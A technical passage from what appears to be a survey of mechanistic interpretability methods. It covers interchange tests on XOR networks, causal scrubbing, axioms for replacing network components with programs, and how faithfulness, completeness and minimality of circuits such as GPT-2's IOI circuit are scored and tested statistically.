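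They first looked for circuits in the network that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed, and then for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. Separately, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that gave each algorithm an IIA of 1.

| Search | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without errors | 85 |
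| Consistent ways to label those circuits with logic gates | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
| Places where one of the two algorithms has an IIA of 1 | 159 |

Each algorithm passed the interchange test somewhere in the network. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. The other checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accepts either. The two algorithms differ in which intermediate facts the network would have to compute.

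The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

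These counts need careful interpretation because the task allows so few tests. Two binary inputs give only four cases, so an alignment needs to pass just 16 base-source pairs per variable to reach perfect IIA. The search tries many alignments against those pairs, so it would be surprising if only one passed. Researchers can run thousands of varied tests on a language model, which should eliminate many candidates, but the model also has vastly more places to search for an alignment.

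Some of the explanations also differ only in notation. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed:

- not (A and B), and (A or B)
- not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]
- the second formula, and (A or B)
- not {[(A and B) or not (A or B)] or not (A or B)}

The second formula uses the same neurons as the first, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed in both intermediate variables. The last two formulas compute XOR and then add a step that can't change the answer. Calling the four formulas incompatible algorithms overstates their disagreement, although the two algorithms tested on the first network differ substantively.

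### Whether an explanation has to be unique

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Several explanations can do that equally well, just as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the same motions in different terms and make the same predictions. In the paper's interpretation of the dispute about the subspace illusion, Wu and colleagues defend explanations that support prediction and control, while Makelov and colleagues ask for the mechanism the network actually uses.

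The case for requiring a unique explanation is that people usually want to know how the network works, and incompatible explanations leave that unsettled. Researchers could add stricter criteria, but the obvious one, preferring the simplest explanation, didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. It's also hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one more component. The paper suggests requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component, or to pass several different kinds of test.

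The pragmatic view is easier to defend when two explanations make the same predictions for every possible intervention, because choosing between them is then largely a matter of convenience. But two explanations that agree on all the swaps in a test set may disagree about other swaps, about ablation, or about new inputs. If they do, at least one of them will also fail at prediction and control, and the practical response is to run an intervention on which they disagree. In GPT-2's layer 8 MLP, for example, the learned direction alone suggested that the layer carries the position signal, but patching the whole layer cast doubt on that conclusion.

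## Causal scrubbing and replacing components by their description

Causal scrubbing tests predictions that nothing will change, whereas an interchange intervention tests predicted changes in the network's answer. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that should be harmless if the explanation is right, many in the same run, and measures how much the network's performance drops. A more ambitious test replaces a component with its written description.

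### One scrubbed run, step by step

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method in 2022. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the proposed algorithm, and a mapping from each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. Any part of the network without a counterpart in the algorithm should be irrelevant. The mapping specifies where the network stores a value but not how it encodes the value, so the method doesn't require training a rotation or other alignment map.

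Suppose a network receives two digits and has to say whether their sum is odd or even. The hypothesis is that component A detects whether the first digit is even, component B does the same for the second digit, the output layer compares the two results, and component C is irrelevant. Scrubbing starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Pick a reference input at random, say (4, 7). The right answer is "odd".
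2. Since 4 is even, A's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input whose first digit is even. Draw one of these at random, say (8, 1).
3. A should use only the first digit, so keep the 8 and take the second digit from another random input, say a 3. Run A on (8, 3).
4. Treat B the same way. Since 7 is odd, draw an input whose second digit is odd, say (2, 9), keep the 9, and take a random first digit, say a 6. Run B on (6, 9).
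5. Run C on any random input, say (1, 1).
6. Pass the three activations to the output layer and record the loss for the answer "odd".

Only the parity of each digit in the reference input remains. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still do about as well as it does on (4, 7). But if A instead detects digits above 4, and the output layer uses that, step 2 will reverse A's value 48% of the time and the loss will probably rise. In a deeper network, the procedure repeats steps 2 and 3 at every component until it reaches the input.

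After many such runs, the usual score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the network's outputs are randomly paired with other inputs' right answers. The score is 100% if scrubbing does no harm. It can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly a percentage of anything.

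### Results on brackets and repeated text

Redwood's first test was on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The basic hypothesis was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Under this hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the sequence starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed brackets, while head 2.1 checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Redwood then specified how the heads get this information. For example, head 0.0 should supply heads 1.0 and 2.0 with the proportion of brackets that are open.

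| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The three heads' jobs, and how 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| The three heads' jobs, and how 2.1 gets its information | 84% |
| All of these | 72% |

More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. Testing the full hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 different inputs in one run.

The 72% is less impressive than it sounds. Scrubbing raised the network's loss from 0.0003 to 1.22. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of only 0.57. The score is high because shuffling the answers of a very confident network produces a very large loss. That confidence also means each mistake adds a lot to the loss, so the scrubbed network could still be giving a lot of correct information.

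The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. If a text contains "Dursley" and later "Durs", these heads help the model predict "ley". In the standard explanation, a previous-token head in the first layer marks "ley" as the token that follows "urs". When "urs" appears again, an induction head uses that mark to attend to "ley" and copies it. The induction head's query and value should therefore depend only on the tokens themselves, and its key only on the previous-token head.

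The detailed write-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, uses a different baseline. The model's loss was 0.160 on text where induction is likely to help, and rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on unrelated text. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 gap.

| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
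| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. The same, but queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. The same, but four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As in 2, but for queries, three heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

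The standard explanation mostly fails on the query. The table also shows that a higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. Hypothesis 3 scores highest, largely because it exempts four heads from testing. The researchers preferred hypothesis 4, which scores five points lower but makes a definite claim about what three of those heads do.

It's hard to say how good 86% is. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the Redwood Research post, commented a few months later that he had been wrong to think he could interpret such scores. They might mean that an explanation is mostly right but missing minor details, or that it is too incomplete to be useful. He suggested testing whether an explanation helps with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In a later review, he wrote that the method's main contribution had been negative results, which helped persuade the team to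 stop working on interpretability. He suspected that one reason few others had adopted the method was that it makes their explanations look bad.

### Why the cost grows with the number of paths

Suppose component A feeds both B and C, and the hypothesis is that B and C use different facts about A's input. Testing both claims in one run requires two versions of A's activation, one for B and one for C. Causal scrubbing therefore treats the network as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the components along it. This permits combinations of inputs that no ordinary patch can produce, because an ordinary patch gives A the same value everywhere.

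The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. If every attention and MLP layer in GPT-2 small mattered, and each one read from all the earlier ones, a path could pass through or skip each of the 24 layers, giving $2^{24}$ paths, or about 17 million. A hypothesis with few connections takes much less compute to test, but it is correct only if the missing connections don't matter.

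### Different steps with the same result

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two hypotheses that sort inputs into the same groups at every step. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) demonstrates this on a program that compares two digits from 1 to 9 by first taking their reciprocals. The scrubbed loss was 0 both for the correct hypothesis and for the incorrect one that the program compares the digits directly. Random labels gave a loss of 0.49.

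More generally, scrubbing tests each step of a hypothesis only by its inputs and outputs, so the hypothesis that part of a network sorts a list will pass whichever sorting method the network uses. Scheurer and colleagues recommend more specific hypotheses. Breaking "sorts a list" into the steps of one sorting method would usually expose a network that uses another. This doesn't help with the reciprocals, though, because $x$ and $1/x$ carry the same information.

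The method can work well when two hypotheses do differ in what information they keep. Scheurer and colleagues also scrubbed a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, testing a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. Exchanging the first two digits added no loss, which is correct because their sum stays the same. Otherwise, the loss rose with the number of intermediate sums a hypothesis got wrong.

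### Errors that cancel

The usual score compares average losses, so improvements on some inputs can hide damage on others. If a network's losses on two inputs are 1 and 3, and scrubbing changes both to 2, the average stays at 2 and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

Scheurer and colleagues built two examples. In one, the task is to compute the XOR of two bits, but the program returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. Scrubbing it under the false hypothesis that it returns the second bit still leaves it wrong half the time, so the test doesn't reject the hypothesis.

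In the other example, the program should add a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but it adds 2 too many. Its average error is therefore 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, which allows scrubbing to replace it at random:

| Replacement | Share of runs | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

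The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels. Both programs perform badly before scrubbing, which matters because scrubbing can't improve on a loss of zero. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise particular caution with models that do poorly on the task, and recommend checking the loss on individual inputs. In the second example, the error changes in half the runs, so this check would reveal the problem.

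Another option is to compare the network's full output before and after scrubbing. In the comments on the post, a Redwood researcher objected that this penalises a hypothesis for failing to explain random noise. A critic replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may matter on another. That seems a good reason to at least report the comparison.

Redwood Research describes other ways for an incomplete hypothesis to pass. If a hypothesis omits GPT-2 small's negative name movers, scrubbing can replace their outputs with irrelevant ones. This can stop them from counteracting the name movers and make the rest of the circuit look better than it is. If two facts always occur together in the test data, scrubbing can't determine which one a component detects. To catch omissions, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score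 a lot, the original omitted something important. Redwood had not yet made this work in general, because the adversary may want to divide the network into parts in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis.

### Which tests are stricter

Full causal abstraction compares the network and the algorithm on every variable, whereas the interchange test compares only their outputs. A third approach, locally consistent abstraction, checks every variable but only one step at a time. It uses an explicit translation from activations to the algorithm's values. Running a component and translating its output must give the same value as translating the component's inputs and running the algorithm's corresponding step on them.

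An explanation that satisfies full causal abstraction also passes the interchange test and is locally consistent. There is probably no other fixed order among the methods. Causal scrubbing is stricter than the rest in mixing more inputs, but more lenient in making only replacements that leave the algorithm's values unchanged. Each of these explanations divides the methods differently:

| Explanation | Methods that accept it | Methods that reject it |
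|---|---|---|
| Every component just stores all its inputs | Causal scrubbing | The other three |
| The algorithm includes invented steps that never affect the output | Causal scrubbing, interchange test | Causal abstraction, local consistency |
| The network averages two copies of a circuit, and the algorithm has only one | Local consistency, in many cases | The other three |

Causal scrubbing accepts the explanation in the first row because it permits no replacements. If every detail of every activation matters, nothing is interchangeable.

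Whether the third explanation should pass depends on its purpose. Knowing about one copy may be enough to understand how the answer arises on ordinary inputs, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both.

The methods also treat small errors differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the algorithm does the same with slightly less precise numbers. The error at each step is small, but over a long simulation the results diverge completely, so the explanation will score very badly on any test based on the final output.

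### Four tests that insert the description

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) require a description to match the network both one step at a time and cumulatively. They divide the network into components $t_1, \dots, t_n$ that run in sequence, and write the description as a program with matching steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after component $i$ into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates the symbols back into activations, so that part of the network can run on the program's results.

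Let $T_i(x)$ be the network's activations after $i$ components, $H_i(x)$ the program's result after $i$ steps, and $R_i$ the rest of the network. The four axioms require these equations to hold for every $i$ on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs:

| Axiom | Equation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(x)$ | The program's first $i$ steps reach the same intermediate result as the network |
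| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))$ | Step $i$ alone gives the right result when it starts from the network's own activations |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(H_i(x)))$ | The network gives the same answer when the program replaces its first $i$ components |
| Component replaceability | $t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))))$ | The network gives the same answer when the program replaces component $i$ alone |

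Good results on the component tests don't guarantee good results on the prefix tests, because errors compound. A component test runs each step on the network's real activations, whereas a prefix test runs it on the output of the earlier steps, including their errors. If ten steps each fail on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program can fail on 50%. If the failures are independent, it can fail on about 40%. With 20 steps at the same failure rate, the component tests no longer guarantee that the program is right on any input.

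Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that predicts whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and up to five variables. The model was right 99.76% of the time.

Palumbo and colleagues explain the model in three steps. The first layer gathers each clause into one place. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that are true under particular assignments, out of the 32 possible assignments of the five variables. The model then answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is sufficiently active. They described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if the formula is true under any of them. The other description uses decision trees, which also allow an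 assignment to make a neuron less active.

| Test of the 34 neurons | Error rate, decision trees | Error rate, simpler description |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Replacing the model up to these neurons | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| The same, without amplification | 24.9% | 13.5% |

These rates are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals. The simpler description is clearly worse at predicting what the neurons do, but it preserves the model's answers better. This is probably because one active neuron is enough for "satisfiable", so many mistakes about the others don't change the answer. A test of only the final answer would have ranked the less accurate description higher.

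The amplification is part of $\gamma$, which writes the program's results into the network. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its value exceeded 0.5, but set it to 2 when the program described it as active. Without this boost, the share of changed answers rose from about 1% to about 25%. So the 1% error rate depends on $\gamma$ as well as the decision trees, and the strength of a neuron's activity matters, which the labels "active" and "inactive" don't capture. This doesn't refute the explanation, but anyone reporting a replacement score should also report how it changes with reasonable alternatives for $\gamma$.

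The definition of "equal" can matter even more. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a well-known explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network represents the numbers as sines and cosines, combines them using trigonometric identities, and chooses the answer that best fits the result. The explanation passed all four axioms with no errors. But for the middle step, the researchers counted two intermediate states as equal if both had the same effect on everything later. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate on that step's equivalence tests was 100%, so the explanation gets the step's effects right but not its numerical values.

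The axioms can distinguish the reciprocal program from direct comparison only if the translations $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are restricted. A linear translation can turn $1/x$ into $x$ for at most two values of $x$, but an arbitrary function can take the reciprocal itself, so the wrong description passes. Flexible alignment maps cause the same problem in interchange tests. Replacing one component at a time can also miss errors when the network has a redundant copy of that component. Palumbo and colleagues therefore sketch a version that replaces several at once, but they have no efficient way to run it.

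### Attention heads replaced by Python programs

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) scaled up this kind of replacement to ordinary language models in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They recorded where each attention head attends on a collection of simple children's stories, then gave a summary of the head's patterns to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. That model wrote a Python program to predict the head's attention from the text alone, and revised it once after seeing its best and worst predictions. This produced 1,664 programs for the heads of four models, at a cost of about $150.

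The measure of fit between the real attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the predicted ones $\hat A_{ij}$ is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Hayes and colleagues then searched the whole library for the program that best fits each head. In GPT-2 small, the best program was one written for a different head 96% of the time, and choosing it raised the mean fit from 0.46 to 0.61. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the share was 99.9% and the mean fit rose from 0.28 to 0.67. This suggests that the programs mostly capture generic patterns, such as attending to the first token, rather than what is distinctive about a head.

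To test the programs causally, the researchers substituted their predictions for the heads' real attention weights, starting with the heads that fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on the kind of stories used to write the programs. They compared this with two controls:

- **A program from the wrong category.** The researchers sorted the programs into six broad types and gave each head a random program of a different type from its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads.
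- **No head at all.** Setting the heads' outputs to zero did less damage than the wrong programs. It did more damage than the right programs in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama there was no visible difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

The wrong-category control shows that the model doesn't work with just any attention pattern. But the control is easy to beat, because a wrong pattern makes a head write misleading information, which is worse than writing nothing. The six types also overlap more than Hayes and colleagues intended, and they failed the team's own check for distinctness. This probably makes the control more lenient, since some of the "wrong" programs may resemble the right ones.

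Deleting the head is the more informative comparison, and it weakens the most striking result. Hayes and colleagues found that programs could replace 30–40% of heads without much loss on question-answering tests, and concluded that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But on the same tests, deleting heads was nearly as harmless until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. As with weight swaps, a successful replacement is weak evidence that a program captures what a head does if the tests barely depend on that head. The heads replaced later provide better evidence, because the programs outperformed deletion there. Another useful control would be to replace each head's attention with its average pattern, or to make every head attend to the first token. If either worked as well as the programs, the programs would add little.

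The programs also describe only where a head attends, not what it writes. One program could therefore fit both the name movers and the negative name movers in GPT-2, even though they have opposite effects.

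## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

Proposing a circuit means claiming that certain parts of the model perform a task and that the rest of the model isn't needed for it. Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the full model, complete if it contains every part the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts.

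### Scoring a circuit against the model

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how well the remaining parts perform. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) score the result with this formula in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure such as the average logit difference, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. If the replacement activations come from a corrupted input, $m(\varnothing)$ is the model's result on that input.

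Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the model, −2 for the corrupted run and 2.5 for the circuit. The circuit recovers 4.5 of the 6 points between the corrupted run and the model, so its faithfulness is 0.75. Dividing 2.5 by 4 without subtracting the corrupted run's value would give 0.63. Wang and colleagues used this second ratio for IOI. Their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, which leaves a gap of about 0.46.

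If a circuit leaves out heads that suppress the right answer, as the negative name movers do, its logit difference might be 5, for a faithfulness of 7/6, or 1.17. This circuit does the task better than the model, but it is a worse explanation than one that scores 1, because it omits something the model does. A circuit can also omit heads and still score exactly 1. If it lacks one head that adds 1 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 1, the two errors cancel.

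### Redundant heads

A circuit can also be perfectly faithful and still omit half the mechanism. For example, a model might have two heads, A and B, that can each produce the right answer alone, so the logit difference is 4 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does.

| Heads ablated | Full model | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
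| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Circuit {A} has a faithfulness of 1, but it wrongly predicts that the model will fail without A. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion detects this by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way. For every set $K$ of parts of the circuit, the difference

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(N \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference and $\setminus K$ means that the parts in $K$ are also ablated. With $K = \{A\}$, the difference is 4 for circuit {A} and 0 for circuit {A, B}.

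The backup heads in GPT-2 small provide this kind of redundancy. A circuit without them might look faithful in normal operation, but it would have almost no components left to write the name if a researcher disabled the name movers.

Redundancy also complicates minimality. Removing either head from {A, B} changes nothing, so a test that removes one part at a time would call both unnecessary. Wang and colleagues instead require that for every part $v$ there is *some* set $K$ of other parts for which

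$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

is large. For head A, $K = \{B\}$ gives a difference of 4, so A belongs in the circuit. This is also what justifies including the backup heads.

Nobody can check these criteria exhaustively on a large circuit, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead searched for subsets that would show their circuit was incomplete. The circuit did much better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests, so their explanation of IOI is incomplete by their own standard.

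### Ablating the circuit and keeping the rest

A cheaper test of completeness is to ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and see whether it can still do the task. Barez and colleagues turn this into a necessity score:

$$\text{Necessity}(C) = 1 - \frac{m(N \setminus C)}{m(N)}$$

In the example above, {A} scores 0 and {A, B} scores 1. By the same formula, the three name movers in GPT-2 small together score only about 0.05, because the backup heads take over. A part that the model uses can therefore have a low necessity score because it has a backup.

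This test corresponds to the case of Wang and colleagues' criterion in which $K$ is the entire circuit. It can miss backups that depend on other parts of the circuit. Suppose an IOI circuit includes the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but not the backup heads. Ablating the whole circuit also removes the S-inhibition signal, which the backup heads presumably need to choose the right name. The model then fails, so the circuit looks complete. Ablating only the name movers would reveal the omission.

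The result also depends on the ablation method. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found that ablating the IOI circuit with activations from corrupted inputs changed the model's behaviour more than ablating the entire model in the same way. This didn't happen with zero ablation. One possible reason is that a corrupted circuit and an intact remainder produce conflicting signals, which the model never has to combine on ordinary inputs. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

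### How the procedure changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure to measure faithfulness. They then rescored the published IOI circuit, changing one choice in the procedure at a time. One choice was whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one later component.

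| Change to the procedure | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher; the median is well over 100% when the test respects token positions |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of a mean | Lower, though for edges the difference wasn't statistically significant |
| Ablate at all token positions, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
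| Compute the mean over more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that name the recipient second | Higher than for sentences that name the recipient first |
| Average the percentages instead of taking a percentage of the averages | Much higher |

The first row is the most troubling because Wang and colleagues' explanation specifies connections at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of it. They would probably have trusted the circuit less if their own test had given a score far above 100% instead of 87%.

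The choice in the last row can have an enormous effect on the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The averages are 2.05 and 1.75, so the circuit recovers 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. On some real sentences, Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely within the middle half of the sentences, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

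Their other cases show that an ablation partly defines the task. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing every activation with a mean leaves the model guessing, with an accuracy of about 33%. Replacing them with activations from an athlete in a different sport supplies evidence for a wrong answer, and accuracy falls to 0%. The circuit itself also scored 0% with this second ablation, though it did far better with the first. (The researchers who proposed it wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.)

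The correct circuit depends on the ablation, even in a model built from a known program. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each letter. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge. The circuit can omit the edge under resampling, which preserves the information because the positions are the same in every input. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit to grade three automatic search methods that used resampling. When Miller and colleagues graded edge-based versions of the methods against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

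*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, by Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), later explained many of the extreme scores for individual sentences. On one sentence testing subject-verb agreement, a circuit with 31 edges missed a perfect score by 0.27, while a larger one missed it by about 80. The largest misses tended to occur on sentences where the full model barely distinguished the two answers, because the formula then divided by a number close to zero. Before this division, the errors on those sentences tended to be smaller than on others.

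Wu and colleagues call this variation largely benign. That seems right for the extreme values, but less so for their finding that the most important edges account for a larger share of the model's response where that response is strong. A circuit of fixed size therefore leaves out a larger share of the computation where the response is weak. This is a real limitation of the circuit on those sentences, even if the score exaggerates it.

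### The benchmark's two circuit scores

Mueller and colleagues responded to the lack of a standard by fixing the corrupted version of every test input and evaluating methods on a private test set. They also separated two aims that researchers had called by the same name, faithfulness. One is to find the parts that help the model do a task. The other is to find every part with a strong effect, including those that suppress the right answer.

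Each aim has its own score. A search method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. With $f(C_k)$ for the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges, the scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards high performance, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the model, so 0 is best. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.75 at every size, its CPR would be 0.75 and its CMD 0.25. If their faithfulness were 1.17 at every size, its CPR would be 1.17 and its CMD 0.17. Raising faithfulness further above 1 therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD.

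The table gives the CMD of several methods from the benchmark's 2025 results. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge without patching the edges separately. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. ARC is a set of school science questions.

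| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| EAP, corrupted inputs | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, corrupted inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with corrupted inputs performed best overall. Patching each edge gives exact effects, yet it did much worse than the approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of single edges don't reliably predict the effect of ablating many edges together. This happens, for example, when heads are redundant.

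The results for mean ablation fit Miller and colleagues' warning. The benchmark tests every circuit with activations from corrupted inputs, so methods that use the same ablation during the search have an advantage. The ranking might differ if the benchmark used mean ablation instead.

Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Sizes above 20% of the edges make up four-fifths of the range, and few people would call a fifth of a model's edges a concise explanation. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.03, which matches the good results in the table. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method finds small faithful circuits, and the faithfulness at each size is more informative than the area.

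### Testing circuits statistically

A score of 87% doesn't show whether a circuit is better than one picked at random, or whether all its edges are needed. Shi and colleagues addressed this with statistical tests for three properties:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should outperform each other about equally often on individual inputs.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
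- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a random edge that the researchers have added to it.

The tests were applied to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, so their mechanisms are known. The docstring circuit fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions, and the greater-than circuit completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year.

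| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The failures are less damaging than they look, because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the model does better, but not by how much. A circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model therefore fails completely. The IOI and greater-than circuits also did well in a more lenient test, where both were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant departure from the ideal, which can also happen when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues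 acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens.

Removing about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, or about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, caused little loss of faithfulness. This suggests that both circuits are larger than they need to be for ordinary inputs. But the test removes edges without first damaging the rest of the circuit, so it can't distinguish a useless edge from one that serves as a backup. Some of the removable edges in the IOI circuit might be necessary for completeness.

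### Circuits that change with the data

Circuits found from different sets of sentences may also differ. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI sentences. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. The standard deviation of the EAP estimates often exceeded their mean, so the approximation added noise to an already variable quantity.

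They then resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each new dataset. They measured the overlap of two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges.

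Changing the search method had a larger effect. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, two versions of the search found IOI circuits with nine and six edges that shared only one edge, giving a Jaccard index of 0.07. But the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 69% of inputs, so their disagreement doesn't show that circuits that match the model well would be equally unstable. Circuits with different edges can also be functionally interchangeable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much both structure and performance vary under resampling, which would help readers distinguish these cases.

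The June 2026 study by Wu and colleagues reduced part of this variation with a better estimate of each edge's effect. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

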